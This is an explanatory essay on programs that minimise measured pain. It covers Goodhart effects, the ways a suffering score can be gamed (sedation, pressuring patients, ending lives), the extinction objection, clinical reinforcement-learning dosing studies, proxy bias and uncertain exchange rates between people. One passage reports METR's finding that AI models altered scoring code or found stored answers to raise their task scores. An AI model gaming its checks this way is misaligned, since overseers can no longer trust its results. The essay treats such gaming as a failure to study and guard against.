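Suppose a hospital compares 1,000 treatment plans, and the relief it records for each plan is the real relief plus an error. The real relief and the error are independent and normally distributed. Real relief typically differs from the average by 1 point, and the error is typically 2 points. If the hospital only wants the average relief across all the plans, it can ignore the errors because they mostly cancel, as they do when researchers apply disability weights to a large population.

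A program that picks the plan with the most recorded relief does much worse. The plan it picks typically scores about 7.2 points above the average, but only 1.4 of those points are real relief. The real share is 1²/(1² + 2²), or a fifth. The hospital still gains from this plan, but the best one on the list would have given about 3.2 points.

Rare but enormous errors do more damage, because they can make the result worse as the program searches through more plans. Suppose the records are exact, except that one plan in a thousand has a fault that makes all pain seem to disappear. A program choosing among ten plans will almost always find the best one. A program choosing among 10,000 will almost certainly choose a faulty one, and the real relief will then be no better than average.

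Differences in how people use a rating scale also skew the program's choices, always towards the same people. Suppose ten patients would all get the same relief from a dose, but five would report it as a drop of 4 points and the other five as a drop of 2. A program with five doses gives them all to the first group, for a total drop of 20 points, whereas choosing patients at random would give 15 on average. The real relief is the same either way, but the patients who report smaller drops get nothing. The first group would still get every dose if it helped them only 60 per cent as much as the others, because they would report a drop of 2.4 points and the others a drop of 2.

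Economists call the general pattern Goodhart's law, the tendency of a statistical regularity to break down once people use it to control something. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, count it among the reasons it is hard to give a powerful AI system the right goals. They also describe a failure that can occur without measurement error. Suppose people need two goods, but the objective counts only the first. Providing the second uses resources and adds nothing to the objective, so the optimiser cuts it to the minimum. If nurses' time counts only when it lowers pain ratings, a program will take nurses away from helping patients eat whenever the same hour could lower anyone's rating by a tenth of a point.

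### Experiments with over-optimised rewards

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. They let one large reward model stand in for human judgement and called it the gold model. They trained other reward models to imitate its choices, and then optimised a chatbot's answers against the imitations. The imitation's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. When the chatbot wrote many answers and kept the one with the highest score, the gold score roughly followed

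G = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far optimisation has moved the chatbot's answers from its original ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. If α were 1 and β were 0.1, G would peak at 2.5 when d is 5 and return to 0 when d is 10. Larger reward models, and those trained on more data, allowed more optimisation before the gold score fell.

In 2025 the evaluation organisation METR reported that some of the most capable language models had tried to raise their scores on programming tasks by changing the scoring code or finding the stored answer.

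These experiments are good evidence that optimising an imperfect score can backfire, but they don't show how soon that would happen with a suffering score. A chatbot can choose among a huge number of answers, while a program that can only give one dose to Ana or Ben has little room to exploit a fault in the score. The researchers could use the gold model to see where the gold score peaked, but a hospital has no gold measure of pain, so it could keep optimising past the peak without noticing.

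### Ways to lower a total of reported pain

Suppose Ana's pain would stay at 8 and Ben's at 5 for the next ten hours if nobody did anything, a total of 130 point-hours. A program that can do more than give one dose has several ways to lower that total.

| Action | Recorded total over ten hours | What the total leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the cause of Ana's pain, so that her rating falls to 3 | 80 | Everything after the ten hours |
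| Get both patients to give ratings 3 points lower | 70 | Pain that nobody reports |
| Sedate Ana and record her as 0 | 50 | Her waking life, and pain she can't report |
| Move Ana to another ward | 50 | Her pain after she leaves |
| End Ana's life | 50 | The rest of her life |

Treating the cause lowers the total least, and can even raise it for a while. Suppose an operation would increase Ben's pain from 5 to 7 for two weeks and then reduce it to 1. A program that looks only two weeks ahead would refuse the operation because it adds 28 point-days in that time. Over a year, the operation lowers the total by 1,376 point-days, so looking further ahead would fix this problem. But predictions get less reliable further into the future, and a long horizon also increases the apparent benefit of ending a life.

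In the sedation case, the score omits what Ana loses by being unconscious. Designers could add c points to the score for each hour of sedation. At c = 6, the program would sedate Ana whenever her pain was above 6, even if she would rather be awake to see her family. At c = 11, it would never sedate anyone, including a patient having burns cleaned. The right value of c depends on what the patient wants to be awake for, so no single value will work for everyone.

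A program might get fewer or lower reports of pain by asking for ratings only when patients are comfortable, or by telling them that high ratings will delay their discharge. If the hospital counts every missing rating as a 10, the program could lower the score by waking people all night to ask how they feel. Having someone else collect the ratings is a better fix, but it doesn't help if the program has already influenced what patients are willing to say.

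Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, used to pay hospitals partly according to a survey that asked patients how well staff had controlled their pain. Some doctors complained that tying payment to pain ratings pressured them to prescribe opioids. In 2016 Medicare decided to drop the pain questions from its payment formula, though officials knew of no study that linked the survey scores to prescribing.

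Patients can distort ratings too. The ward program compares drops in rating, so if Ben claims to be at 9 before the dose and expects to report 3 after it, his drop appears to be 6 and he gets the dose instead of Ana. At first, people who answer honestly lose out. Once patients learn that exaggerating works, everyone who wants relief has a reason to claim a 10, and the ratings no longer distinguish between them.

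**Changed standards.** People adapt to long-lasting pain, so a program could also lower the score by waiting until patients gave the same pain a smaller number. The score doesn't account for this change in what a point means. Nurses could ask a patient to rate last year's pain again on the scale she uses now, and compare that with her rating today. This would separate less pain from a changed scale if she remembered last year's pain accurately, but memory of pain is unreliable.

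A hospital can stop the program from lowering its suffering score through transfers by fixing the list of patients at the start and following everyone on it. The program could then lower the score by keeping people in severe pain from being admitted. The hospital would also need pain ratings from patients who have gone home. If it keeps using each patient's last rating, the program will score best by discharging people just after a dose of painkiller.

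Over a long enough period, a fixed penalty for each death won't stop the program from favouring early death, because everyone dies once. The total penalty is the same whatever the program does, and an earlier death still reduces suffering. A penalty for each hour of life lost works better. If it is below 10 points an hour, the score for the worst pain, the program will still favour death for someone whose pain is bad enough. A penalty above 10 will make the program prolong the life of a dying patient in agony who wants the treatment to stop. Designers may reasonably prefer to err towards prolonging life, but then doctors and patients need the power to overrule the program.

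### The extinction objection

The philosopher R. N. Smart described the extreme version of this problem in 1958. Karl Popper had suggested in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that public policy should aim to minimise avoidable suffering instead of maximising happiness. Smart called the general principle negative utilitarianism and imagined a ruler with a weapon that could kill everyone instantly and painlessly. People would otherwise suffer at least a little before they died, so using the weapon would reduce suffering, and the principle would require the ruler to use it.

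A standard economic objective avoids this conclusion because of where it puts the zero point. Growiec and Prettner ask how much risk of extinction a benevolent planner should accept in exchange for faster economic growth from AI. Their objective has roughly this form:

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) u(t) M(t) dt

Here u(t) is utility at time t, M(t) is the probability that humanity still exists, and ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future. Growiec and Prettner set utility after death at 0 and assume it is never negative during life, so lowering M can never raise W. They conclude that the planner would pay a great deal to prevent extinction.

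If we replace u(t) with −s(t), where s is suffering, the integral's highest possible value is 0, and making M zero immediately is guaranteed to reach it. The planner would therefore try to cause extinction, which it would have tried to prevent under the original objective.

Popper's defenders can reply that he offered a principle for policymakers to use alongside others, such as tolerance and resistance to tyranny. That seems fair, but the defence doesn't apply to a program whose only objective is to minimise suffering.

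A weaker negative utilitarianism also counts happiness, but gives it less weight. Suppose a typical life contains 10 units of suffering and 30 of happiness. If suffering counts w times as much as happiness, ending that life painlessly is an improvement when w is above 3. Extinction is therefore not an improvement if w is low enough, but the program needs a measure of happiness in the same units as suffering and a defensible value for w.

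Others would minimise frustrated preferences. Most people want to go on living, so killing them would frustrate one of their strongest preferences. This counts against using Smart's weapon, but not decisively, because it might be outweighed by all the frustrated preferences that future generations would otherwise have. This view also gives much less reason against painlessly preventing births.

Someone who tried to destroy the world would probably fail and cause terrible suffering, and people who want to reduce suffering usually do better by cooperating with those who disagree with them. These are good reasons for any person not to try. But they depend on the attempt being likely to fail, so they would be a weak safeguard against a system powerful enough to succeed.

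In *The World Destruction Argument*, the philosopher Simon Knutsson points out that ordinary utilitarianism has a similar problem. If someone could kill everyone and replace them with happier beings, maximising total happiness would seem to require it. This is a good reply to critics who reject negative utilitarianism in favour of the ordinary kind, but it also gives designers a reason to be wary of both.

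Roff (2020) argues more generally in *Expected Utilitarianism* that systems trained on rewards reason like hedonistic act utilitarians, who judge each act by the pleasure and pain it produces, and so face the same old objections. The comparison is useful, but maximising a reward doesn't commit a system to hedonism, because the reward can include a penalty for killing or breaking a promise that applies however much pleasure would follow. Which objections apply to a system depends on what its designers put in the reward.

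### Total against average suffering

Some of the incentive to remove people comes from using a total, so designers might consider minimising average suffering instead. Growiec and Prettner compare the corresponding objectives for welfare. What they call the Benthamite objective counts the number of people N(t) as well as their utility, while the Millian one, after John Stuart Mill, leaves the number out:

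Total: ∫ e^(−ρt) N(t) u(t) M(t) dt

Average: ∫ e^(−ρt) u(t) M(t) dt

They argue that a powerful AI system maximising the total would aim for an enormous population with lives barely worth living, which Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. A system maximising the average would aim for a small population, and might use anything from birth control to killing to reach it. Their third objective is Rawls's maximin rule.

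With suffering, the total no longer favours a large population. Suppose 90 people are at level 1 and ten are at level 9.

| Population | Total suffering | Average suffering |
|---|---|---|
| The original 100 people | 180 | 1.80 |
| Without the ten at level 9 | 90 | 1.00 |
| Without ten of those at level 1 | 170 | 1.89 |
| With 100 more people at level 1.7 | 350 | 1.75 |
| Nobody | 0 | Undefined |

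Removing anyone who suffers lowers the total, but removing a person lowers the average only if they suffer more than average. A program minimising the average would therefore gain nothing at first by removing people at level 1. But removing the worst off lowers the average, which puts more people above it, and a program that kept going would leave only those who suffer least. Creating 100 people at level 1.7 also lowers the average, although it helps nobody who already exists and adds 170 units of suffering.

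Growiec and Prettner also give a general formula in which a number ν, between 0 and 1, sets how much population size counts. A version for suffering multiplies the average by N^ν. With ν at 0.5, the original population scores 18.0. Adding the 100 people raises the score to 24.7, so the program would no longer create them. But removing ten people at level 1 lowers the score slightly, to 17.9, so the program would remove them, which it would not do if it were minimising the average.

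If designers instead always divide by the original 100 people and count the dead as 0, the score ranks outcomes the same way as the total, and removing the ten worst-off people lowers it from 1.80 to 0.90. An average is a sensible way to compare two wards of different sizes, but a program that can affect who exists needs a separate rule against killing, whether its objective is the average or the total.

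### Dosing pain relief by reinforcement learning

The closest real systems are programs trained on hospital records to recommend drug doses. Early work on anaesthesia aimed for a target reading instead of the lowest possible one. *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019) describes a controller whose reward depended on the distance from a target value of the bispectral index, a measure of brain activity that doctors use to judge how deeply a patient is sedated. Going past the target also counted as an error, so the reward did not favour sedating patients as deeply as possible.

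Lopez-Martinez, Eschenfeldt and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Critical Care Pain Management with Morphine*, believed theirs was the first reinforcement learning system to recommend doses for pain. They trained it on 6,843 intensive-care admissions, and each hour it chose one of 14 levels of morphine, including none. Its reward was

r = ⅓(1 − 2p/10) + ⅓h + ⅓b

Here p is the pain rating from 0 to 10. The heart-rate term, h, and the breathing term, b, are close to 1 well inside the normal range and close to −1 well outside it. The second and third terms were added as a safeguard, because too much morphine can slow a patient's breathing until it stops.

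The repair penalises slowed breathing only weakly. Reducing pain from 10 to 0 adds 2 to the first bracket. If breathing slows from 16 breaths a minute to 8, b falls by only about 1.9, so the reward still rises overall if the heart rate stays normal. Below 8 breaths a minute, b hardly changes, so going from 8 to none lowers the reward by about as much as a fifth of a point of pain.

Nobody knows whether the system would have exploited this, because Lopez-Martinez and colleagues compared its recommendations with what doctors had done and did not test its effect on patients. Doctors gave morphine in 5.8 per cent of hours, and the system recommended it in 99 per cent of those hours. It also recommended more continuous dosing than doctors used, and the researchers cite studies of continuous infusion to defend this. They call the work an illustrative example and suggest a reward that covers more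 of the goals of treatment.

A newer study compares an objective based on pain alone with one that also counts death. Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026), in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, used records of 47,144 stays by 30,087 adults. Their programs recommended hourly doses of opioids and three kinds of sedative, and training penalised them for straying too far from what doctors had done. The reward in each hour was

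rₜ = −w_p × (1/T) × (pₜ/p_max) − w_m × m

T is the length of the stay in hours, pₜ is the reported pain in hour t, and m is 1 if the patient died by 30 days after discharge and 0 otherwise. The second term applies only in the last hour of the stay. One policy gave death no weight (w_m = 0), and the other gave it ten times the weight of pain.

Romero-Hernández and Camara then compared each policy's doses with those that patients in a separate test set had received. Patients whose treatment was closer to either policy tended to report less pain. Those whose treatment was closer to the pain-only policy were slightly more likely to die (a rank correlation of 0.119), while those closer to the joint policy were less likely to die (−0.316). For patients with more illnesses, the pain-only policy recommended more opioids and less of the sedative propofol, while the joint policy recommended less opioids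 and more propofol.

This fits the prediction that optimising a pain score would favour drugs that lower ratings at the expense of survival, but it doesn't show that the pain-only policy would cause any deaths. The policy's doses resembled those that doctors already gave to patients with many illnesses, who were more likely to die anyway. Romero-Hernández and Camara call their findings preliminary and observational, and say they show associations, not causes.

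Propofol makes people unconscious but does little to relieve pain. Some of the link between the joint policy and lower reported pain could therefore come from patients who were too sedated to report any.

The penalty for death can also carry less weight than it seems to, because training multiplied rewards by 0.99 for each hour of delay and this penalty comes only at the end of the stay. Measured from the first hour, death at the end of a three-day stay counts about seven times as much as the worst pain throughout the stay, but death at the end of a 30-day stay counts only about a twentieth as much.

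Adding terms to a reward can also add proxies. *Reinforcement Learning to Prevent Acute Care Events Among Medicaid Populations* uses a reward that penalises emergency visits and hospital stays, rewards reductions in a calculated risk score, and gives a bonus when the help offered matches the patient's main type of risk. A program could earn that bonus without making anyone healthier. The designers also block unsuitable actions, which is safer than penalising them because a large enough reward elsewhere could outweigh a penalty.

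Another option is to keep the outcome that matters out of the reward and use it only to check the results. *Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence* does this by rewarding completed exercises and steady progress and leaving symptoms for later evaluation. Such a check can show when a proxy improves but the outcome does not. In a pilot summarised in *AI Applications for Chronic Condition Self-Management*, ten people with chronic back pain walked 4.9 minutes more a day on a program's advice, but their pain did not differ. With so few people, the pilot could easily have missed a modest benefit, but measuring only walking would have given no sign that pain might not have improved.

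### Cost as a stand-in for need

A well-known example of a misleading health proxy involves money instead of pain. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) studied a commercial program that US health systems used to find patients who needed extra care. The program predicted the cost of each patient's care and used the prediction as a measure of need. Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that cost is an efficient way to summarise health needs and is available in many datasets.

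The program predicted costs fairly accurately for both Black and white patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, because Black patients had less access to care. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Black patients had 26.3 per cent more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same risk score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the proportion of Black patients among those given extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

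This problem has the same form as that of the exchange rate k. If cost were the number of conditions times the spending on each, spending 21 per cent less per condition on one group would produce a gap of this size. Comparing people in dollars then requires knowing how much illness a dollar represents for each of them.

Predicting the proxy more accurately can make this worse. *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* reports a model that predicts costs much better than the standard one. It puts 15.8 per cent of Black patients in the tenth of people with the lowest predicted costs, compared with 10.1 per cent under the standard model. For Hispanic patients the share rises from 12.2 to 22.9 per cent. The new model's shares closely match actual spending, which is what a model for setting payments should predict. If a hospital used these predictions to decide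 who needed help, the more accurate model would direct help away from more of these patients.

Changing what the program predicts helps more. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* used a measure called AEquity to compare Black and white patients whom a program had classed as high-risk. The groups differed significantly when the program predicted total costs (a difference of 0.47), but not when it predicted active chronic conditions. Significant differences remained among lower-risk patients, so the change is only a partial fix.

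An accurate average can also hide errors in the patients a program is most likely to select. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, re-examined synthetic data based on the Obermeyer study. They converted the cost score into a prediction of illness and found no detectable error overall. But when they grouped similar patients, they found that the score predicted too little illness for the sickest third of the records, the patients the program was supposed to find, and too much for the rest. Black patients were over-represented in that third, and the errors still differed by race within it. Because the data are synthetic, the exact sizes of the errors matter less than the pattern.

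### Using reported pain to correct another measure

Reported pain can also reveal faults in a measure that seems more objective. Doctors grade knee arthritis from X-rays, but Black patients in the United States report much more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or from something in the knee that the grades don't measure.

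In 2021 Pierson and colleagues tested this by training a neural network to predict patients' own pain scores from X-rays. They used images from 4,172 people, setting aside 1,295 of those people for testing. The doctors' grade accounted for 9 per cent of the racial gap in pain, and the network's prediction accounted for 43 per cent. In a simulation, replacing the grade with the network's prediction raised the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for replacement surgery from 11 to 22 per cent.

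*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* uses the study as an example of a better measure revealing an inequity that the usual measure missed. The study also bears on whether groups use pain scales differently. The network's only inputs were X-rays, so the part of the gap it accounts for is linked to something visible in the knee and is probably not just a habit of giving higher ratings.

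The network explained only 16 per cent of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10 per cent for the doctors' grade, so it would be a poor guide to which of two patients hurts more. Pierson and colleagues used its predictions to describe patients, not as a quantity for a program to minimise. If a hospital rewarded a program for lowering the predicted pain, the program would favour treatments that changed the X-ray, whether or not they relieved the patient's pain.

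Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, offers a test that designers could run before they use a score. They choose one or more outcomes that the score ought to predict and one that it ought not to. The score passes only if its average prediction error is convincingly larger for the unwanted outcome than for every wanted one:

E[L(unwanted)] > E[L(wanted)]

A suffering score could be tested on whether it predicts patients' later reports of severe pain better than it predicts whether they had complained to the nurses. In Coston's example of university admissions, the test showed that a program predicted the intended outcomes better than it predicted gender, but could not show the same for race.

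The test applies only to yes-or-no outcomes, and failing it doesn't prove that a score is bad. A score can also pass with the wrong exchange rate. For example, it could correctly identify Ana and Ben as the patients in severe pain and still be wrong about which of them the dose would help more.

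## Acting when the exchange rate between people is uncertain

Nobody knows the exact value of k, but a range is sometimes enough to make a decision. The last dose would relieve 2 of Ben's points or 3 of Ana's. If one of Ben's points is worth between 2 and 3 of Ana's, his relief is worth 4 to 6 of her points, so he should have the dose wherever k falls in that range. If k could be anywhere from 1.2 to 3, his relief is worth between 2.4 and 6 of her points, and either of them could benefit more.

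### Ranking options when every rate agrees

Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, noted that economists had concentrated on two extremes, in which welfare is either fully comparable between people or not comparable at all. Many ordinary judgements need more than the second and less than the first, so he developed a continuum of assumptions in between. In his model, as Pivato describes it, a planner adds up weighted utilities but knows only that the right list of weights, w, lies somewhere in a set W. Option x then counts as at least as good as option y if

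Σᵢ wᵢ(uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y)) ≥ 0 for every w in W

If W contains a single list of weights, the rule is the ordinary weighted sum, which ranks every pair of options. If W contains every list of positive weights, x ranks above y only when it is at least as good for everybody, so the rule can't settle the choice between Ana and Ben. Between these extremes, narrowing W lets the rule rank more pairs.

Some questions can be settled even when the exchange rate between people could lie anywhere in a very wide range. Sen asked whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. Suppose Nero gained 10 points and a million Romans lost 5 each. The fire was an improvement only if one of Nero's points was worth more than 500,000 points for anyone else. Pivato thinks many public decisions are like this, such as whether to pay for disaster relief or to quarantine a few people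 to protect millions from a plague. Choosing which of two people gets the last dose is harder because they would benefit by similar amounts.

*Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2009) builds approximate comparisons from a ranking of states that combine a person's physical condition with their psychology. The ranking must agree with each person's own preferences about their physical condition. It must also allow some comparisons between people. For any state Ana could be in, Ben must have one possible state that is clearly better and one that is clearly worse. The ranking can leave other pairs of states unranked.

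Pivato argues that people already make comparisons of this kind when they remember their past or choose their future. Someone who says she became happier after leaving a job is comparing two rather different minds. This is some evidence that psychological differences don't rule out comparison, although Ana can't use memory to compare herself with Ben as she can with her past self.

The gaps could mean that a complete ranking exists but we don't know it, or that there is no fact about how some pairs of states compare. If k has a true value, better evidence could narrow the range until it no longer includes 1.5. Otherwise, the range may never get narrow enough, and assigning probabilities to different values of k makes little sense.

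Requiring one option to be better under every possible exchange rate can be too cautious when many people are involved. Suppose a hospital can relieve 3 points of pain in each of 100 patients on one ward or 2 points in each of 100 patients on another. Each patient's points are worth either 0.5 or 2 units of suffering, with equal probability and independently of everyone else's. In the worst case for the first ward, its relief is worth 150 units and the second ward's is worth 400, so the rule cannot rank the two options. But the expected values are 375 and 250, and the standard deviation of the difference is only about 27, so treating the first ward is almost certainly better.

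### What to do without a verdict

Giving the dose to either patient is better than giving it to nobody, for any positive k. A program that threw the dose away because it couldn't rank Ana and Ben would be misapplying the rule.

It could ask for more information. Suppose Ben tells a nurse that he has had a kidney stone and was thinking of it when he rated tonight's pain. If this raises the bottom of the range from 1.2 to 1.6, he should get the dose. The nurse could also choose a patient while k remains uncertain.

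Waiting makes sense if another dose may arrive soon, but both patients remain in pain in the meantime. Dividing the dose avoids relying on a single value of k, and drawing lots is an alternative when the dose can't be divided. Either method avoids favouring one patient without a reason.

Treating every undecided pair as a tie is riskier. Suppose a program plans to give Ana a drug that relieves 3.2 points of pain. With k between 1.2 and 3, it could switch to relieving 2 of Ben's points, and then to an older drug that relieves 3 of Ana's. Neither switch makes the plan worse at every rate, but the final plan is worse than the first whatever k is. To prevent this, the program could keep a record of the options it has rejected and refuse any plan that is worse than one of them at every rate.

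### Why averaging depends on the unit

If a designer gives each possible value of k a probability and maximises expected relief, who gets the dose can depend on whose points are used, even when the facts and probabilities stay the same. Suppose k is equally likely to be 0.5 or 3. In Ana's points, Ben's relief is worth either 1 or 6, for an average of 3.5, while hers is worth 3, so Ben gets the dose. In Ben's points, Ana's relief is worth either 3/0.5 = 6 or 3/3 = 1, which also averages 3.5, while his is worth 2, so Ana gets it.

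The average of k is 1.75, which is above the 1.5 needed to favour Ben. The average of 1/k is about 1.17, which corresponds to a k of about 0.86. The two calculations disagree about whether to favour Ben because 1.5 lies between 0.86 and 1.75.

This resembles a puzzle about two envelopes, one containing twice as much money as the other. You pick one and call the amount in it x. The other seems equally likely to contain 2x or x/2, an average of 1.25x, so it seems you should switch and then, by the same reasoning, switch back. The mistake is to treat x as one fixed amount. If the envelopes contain £10 and £20, x is £10 when switching would double your money and £20 when it would halve it, so you are equally likely to gain or lose £10 by switching. Similarly, one of Ana's points may not stand for the same amount of suffering when k is 0.5 as when it is 3.

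Hedging doesn't avoid the problem, because the best split still depends on whose points measure the loss. Suppose k lies between 1.2 and 3, and the program divides the dose to minimize the most it could lose by not knowing k. If Ana gets a share f, the largest losses in her points are 0.6(1 − f) when k is 1.2 and 3f when k is 3. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, so Ana should get one sixth. In Ben's points the losses are 0.5(1 − f) and f, so Ana should get one third.

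Averaging the logarithm of k gives the same answer in either unit. If k is equally likely to be 0.5 or 3, the resulting k is about 1.22, which favours Ana. But this choice may not minimise expected suffering, and even a 1 per cent chance that Ben feels nothing would reduce the resulting k to zero.

### Choosing what to hold fixed

If k is uncertain because we lack facts, we can solve the problem by describing the uncertainty fully. Let a be the amount of suffering in one of Ana's points and b the amount in one of Ben's, both in a unit that means the same thing in every case. Ana should get the dose if 3E[a] is greater than 2E[b], where E is the expected value. The probabilities of different values of k aren't enough to decide who should get it, because k is only the ratio b/a.

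| What is uncertain | a and b if k is 0.5 | a and b if k is 3 | Expected relief for Ana | Expected relief for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's points only | 1 and 0.5 | 1 and 3 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Ana's points only | 2 and 1 | 0.33 and 1 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Both | 1.5 and 0.75 | 0.75 and 2.25 | 3.4 | 3 |

If the nurses know Ana's pain well and have only just met Ben, the first row may be the right description. But we need evidence to choose a row, and the evidence about k may not show which patient's points are uncertain.

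Reducing Suffering's *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty* distinguishes this kind of uncertainty from uncertainty about values. In its main example, we can spare either one human or two elephants from temporary pain. By an old estimate, an elephant's brain has about a quarter as many neurons as a human's, and we are unsure whether to count every animal equally or in proportion to its neurons. In human units, the elephants' pain is worth either 2 or 0.5, which averages 1.25, so we should help the elephants. But if we use elephant units, the human's pain averages 1.25 times theirs, so we should help the human.

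If everyone agreed that pain was a certain kind of neural activity, and we just hadn't measured it in elephants, there would be a right unit and the calculation would work. But if we are uncertain how much brain size should matter morally, we have two separate scales of value, and nothing fixes their relative size. Multiplying the scale that favours humans by 1,000 doesn't change how it ranks the options, but it makes the average of the two scales favour the human, by 500.5 to 251. Reducing Suffering calls this another form of the problem of interpersonal comparison.

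Another proposal is to use our own experience as the unit. We know pain from having felt it, so we can ask how closely another person's pain resembles ours, which seems to be a factual question. A nurse could treat both a and b as uncertain and measure them against a pain she remembers, which gives neither patient's scale a special status. This seems sensible for people with similar nervous systems. However, a doctor using his own pain as the unit might reach a different answer from the same evidence, and people can be unsure how two of their own past pains compare.

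Reducing Suffering prefers a moral parliament, in which each view has a share of the votes and the views bargain with one another. Suppose one faction holds that k is 0.5 and another that it is 3, and there is one dose to give tonight and another tomorrow. Tonight's dose would relieve 3 points of Ana's pain or 2 of Ben's, and tomorrow's would relieve 2 of hers or 3 of his. The first faction would give both doses to Ana, and the second would give both to Ben. If they agree to give Ana tonight's dose and Ben tomorrow's, each faction counts more relief than it would expect from a coin toss each night. Measured in Ana's points, the first faction counts 4.5 instead of an average of 3.75, and the second counts 12 instead of an average of 10.

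The factions can reach this agreement without putting their totals on one scale. The designer still has to decide how many votes each view gets and what happens if bargaining fails. If there is only one dose, the factions have nothing to trade and may have to draw lots.

### Eckersley's argument against a single objective

Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about people shouldn't have an objective that ranks every outcome. He relies mostly on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about populations of different sizes. One of them combines four conditions that each seem reasonable:

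1. Some population of very happy people, say 1,000 people at level 100, is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living, however large.
2. Making these people happier and adding others whose lives are worth living doesn't make things worse. So 1,000 people at 101 plus a large crowd at level 1 is at least as good as the original population.
3. If the crowd is large enough, it is at least as good for everyone to be at level 2.
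4. It is better for the same number of people all to be at level 3 than all at level 2.

The last three conditions imply that a huge population at level 3 is better than the original 1,000 people. The first condition rules this out if life at level 3 is barely worth living, so no complete ranking can satisfy all four.

Eckersley's first alternative is a ranking with gaps, like Sen's. He proves that it must leave at least two of the comparisons open, because if only one of the conditions is undecided, the other three already determine its answer.

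His second alternative gives each comparison a probability. Whatever the correct ranking is, it violates at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of violating them add up to at least 1. At least one of these probabilities is therefore 25 per cent or more. For a cycle of n + 1 conditions, this minimum is 1/(n + 1).

These results are correct, but they don't show that a system ought to be uncertain. We could instead reject one of the conditions, as some philosophers do when they accept huge populations with lives barely worth living. Eckersley replies that building in such a choice would be irresponsible while people disagree about it. That is a reasonable political argument, but it depends on the disagreement, not the theorem. A ranking with gaps doesn't satisfy all four conditions either. It avoids contradicting some of them by giving no answer where they require one.

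The theorems also have little to do with the last dose on the ward, where the same two people exist whoever gets it. Arrow's theorem is closer to that problem because it concerns combining the preferences of a fixed group. Eckersley sets it aside partly because its assumption that people's preferences can't be compared may not apply to AI systems. That seems too quick to me, since we still don't know k if a computer chooses between Ana and Ben.

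One of Eckersley's suggestions is that an uncertain system should take the action most likely to be best if its probability leads the next action's by some margin, and otherwise ask a person. This rule gives the same answer in either patient's points, but it ignores how much is at stake. Suppose k has a 60 per cent chance of being 1.6 and a 40 per cent chance of being 0.1. Ben would probably benefit slightly more from the dose, but there is a 40 per cent chance that Ana would benefit far more. Averaging over the two possibilities favours Ana in either patient's points, yet the rule would give Ben the dose if the required margin was 20 percentage points or less.

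Eckersley also conjectures, without proof, that powerful systems whose objectives are open-ended and certain will almost always try to disempower others, while systems with uncertain objectives will do so only to those who threaten a wide range of objectives. Uncertainty about k seems to offer little protection against this. Under any positive k, a lower pain rating counts as an improvement, so a program could still lower ratings without relieving pain. If taking drugs from another hospital would lower both patients' ratings, that would also count as an improvement under any positive k, unless the objective included the other hospital's patients.

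### Diminishing returns on each objective

Designers can also make the choice less sensitive to k. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, give a system several objectives, which can stand for different moral values or different people. They scale each one, transform it and add up the results:

U = Σᵢ f(cᵢxᵢ), where f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x > 0, and f(x) = 1 − e^(−x) otherwise

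Here xᵢ is the change in objective i compared with doing nothing, and cᵢ is that objective's scaling factor. Each further gain counts for less than the one before, while each further loss counts for more.

Suppose the ward has two doses, and a second dose helps a patient as much as the first. Under a simple sum, both go to Ana if k is below 1.5 and both go to Ben if it is above. Under the transformed sum, with Ana's factor set to 1 and Ben's to k, each patient gets one dose for any k above 0.375, so the decision is the same across the whole range from 1.2 to 3. With only one dose, however, the decision under the transformed sum still switches at 1.5.

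The scaling factors still set the exchange rate between people. A plan that lowers Ana's pain by 3 points but raises Ben's by 2 scores about −5.0 when both factors are 1, so the program rejects it. Lowering Ben's factor to 0.25 raises the score to 0.7, and the program accepts the plan.

Smith and colleagues left the factors at 1 and tested the method in four small simulated worlds, where they also made the rewards up to 100 times larger or smaller. They report that it learned faster than an earlier method based on thresholds. The objectives were to complete a task and avoid side effects, such as leaving bottles on the floor, so the tests didn't involve comparing people.

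### Limits that protect individuals

The earlier method first brings each protected objective up to a threshold and only then improves the rest. A version for pain would be:

minimise Σᵢ sᵢ, subject to sᵢ ≤ L for every person i

If L is 6, Ana must get the dose whatever the value of k, because without it she would stay at 8. But the limit compares levels, since it assumes that a 6 is equally bad for both patients. If Ben's 5 is as bad as a 9 would be for Ana, he is over the limit too. Letting each patient set a personal limit replaces that assumption with another, that being over one's own limit is equally urgent for everyone.

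The rule also needs a fallback for when the program can't bring everyone below the limit. The program could minimise the number of people above the limit, which counts each of them equally, or minimise the total excess, which requires k again. Smith and colleagues add that the right threshold may be hard to know in advance, and that strict rules become inflexible as the number of objectives grows. With dozens of objectives, almost any action makes at least one of them worse, so a strict rule would usually favour doing nothing.

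Some limits on a program don't require comparing pain between people. A hospital can forbid a program to sedate anyone without consent, whatever their pain rating. That rule blocks some of the worst ways to lower total pain, but it doesn't help the program choose between Ana and Ben.

### Optimising less

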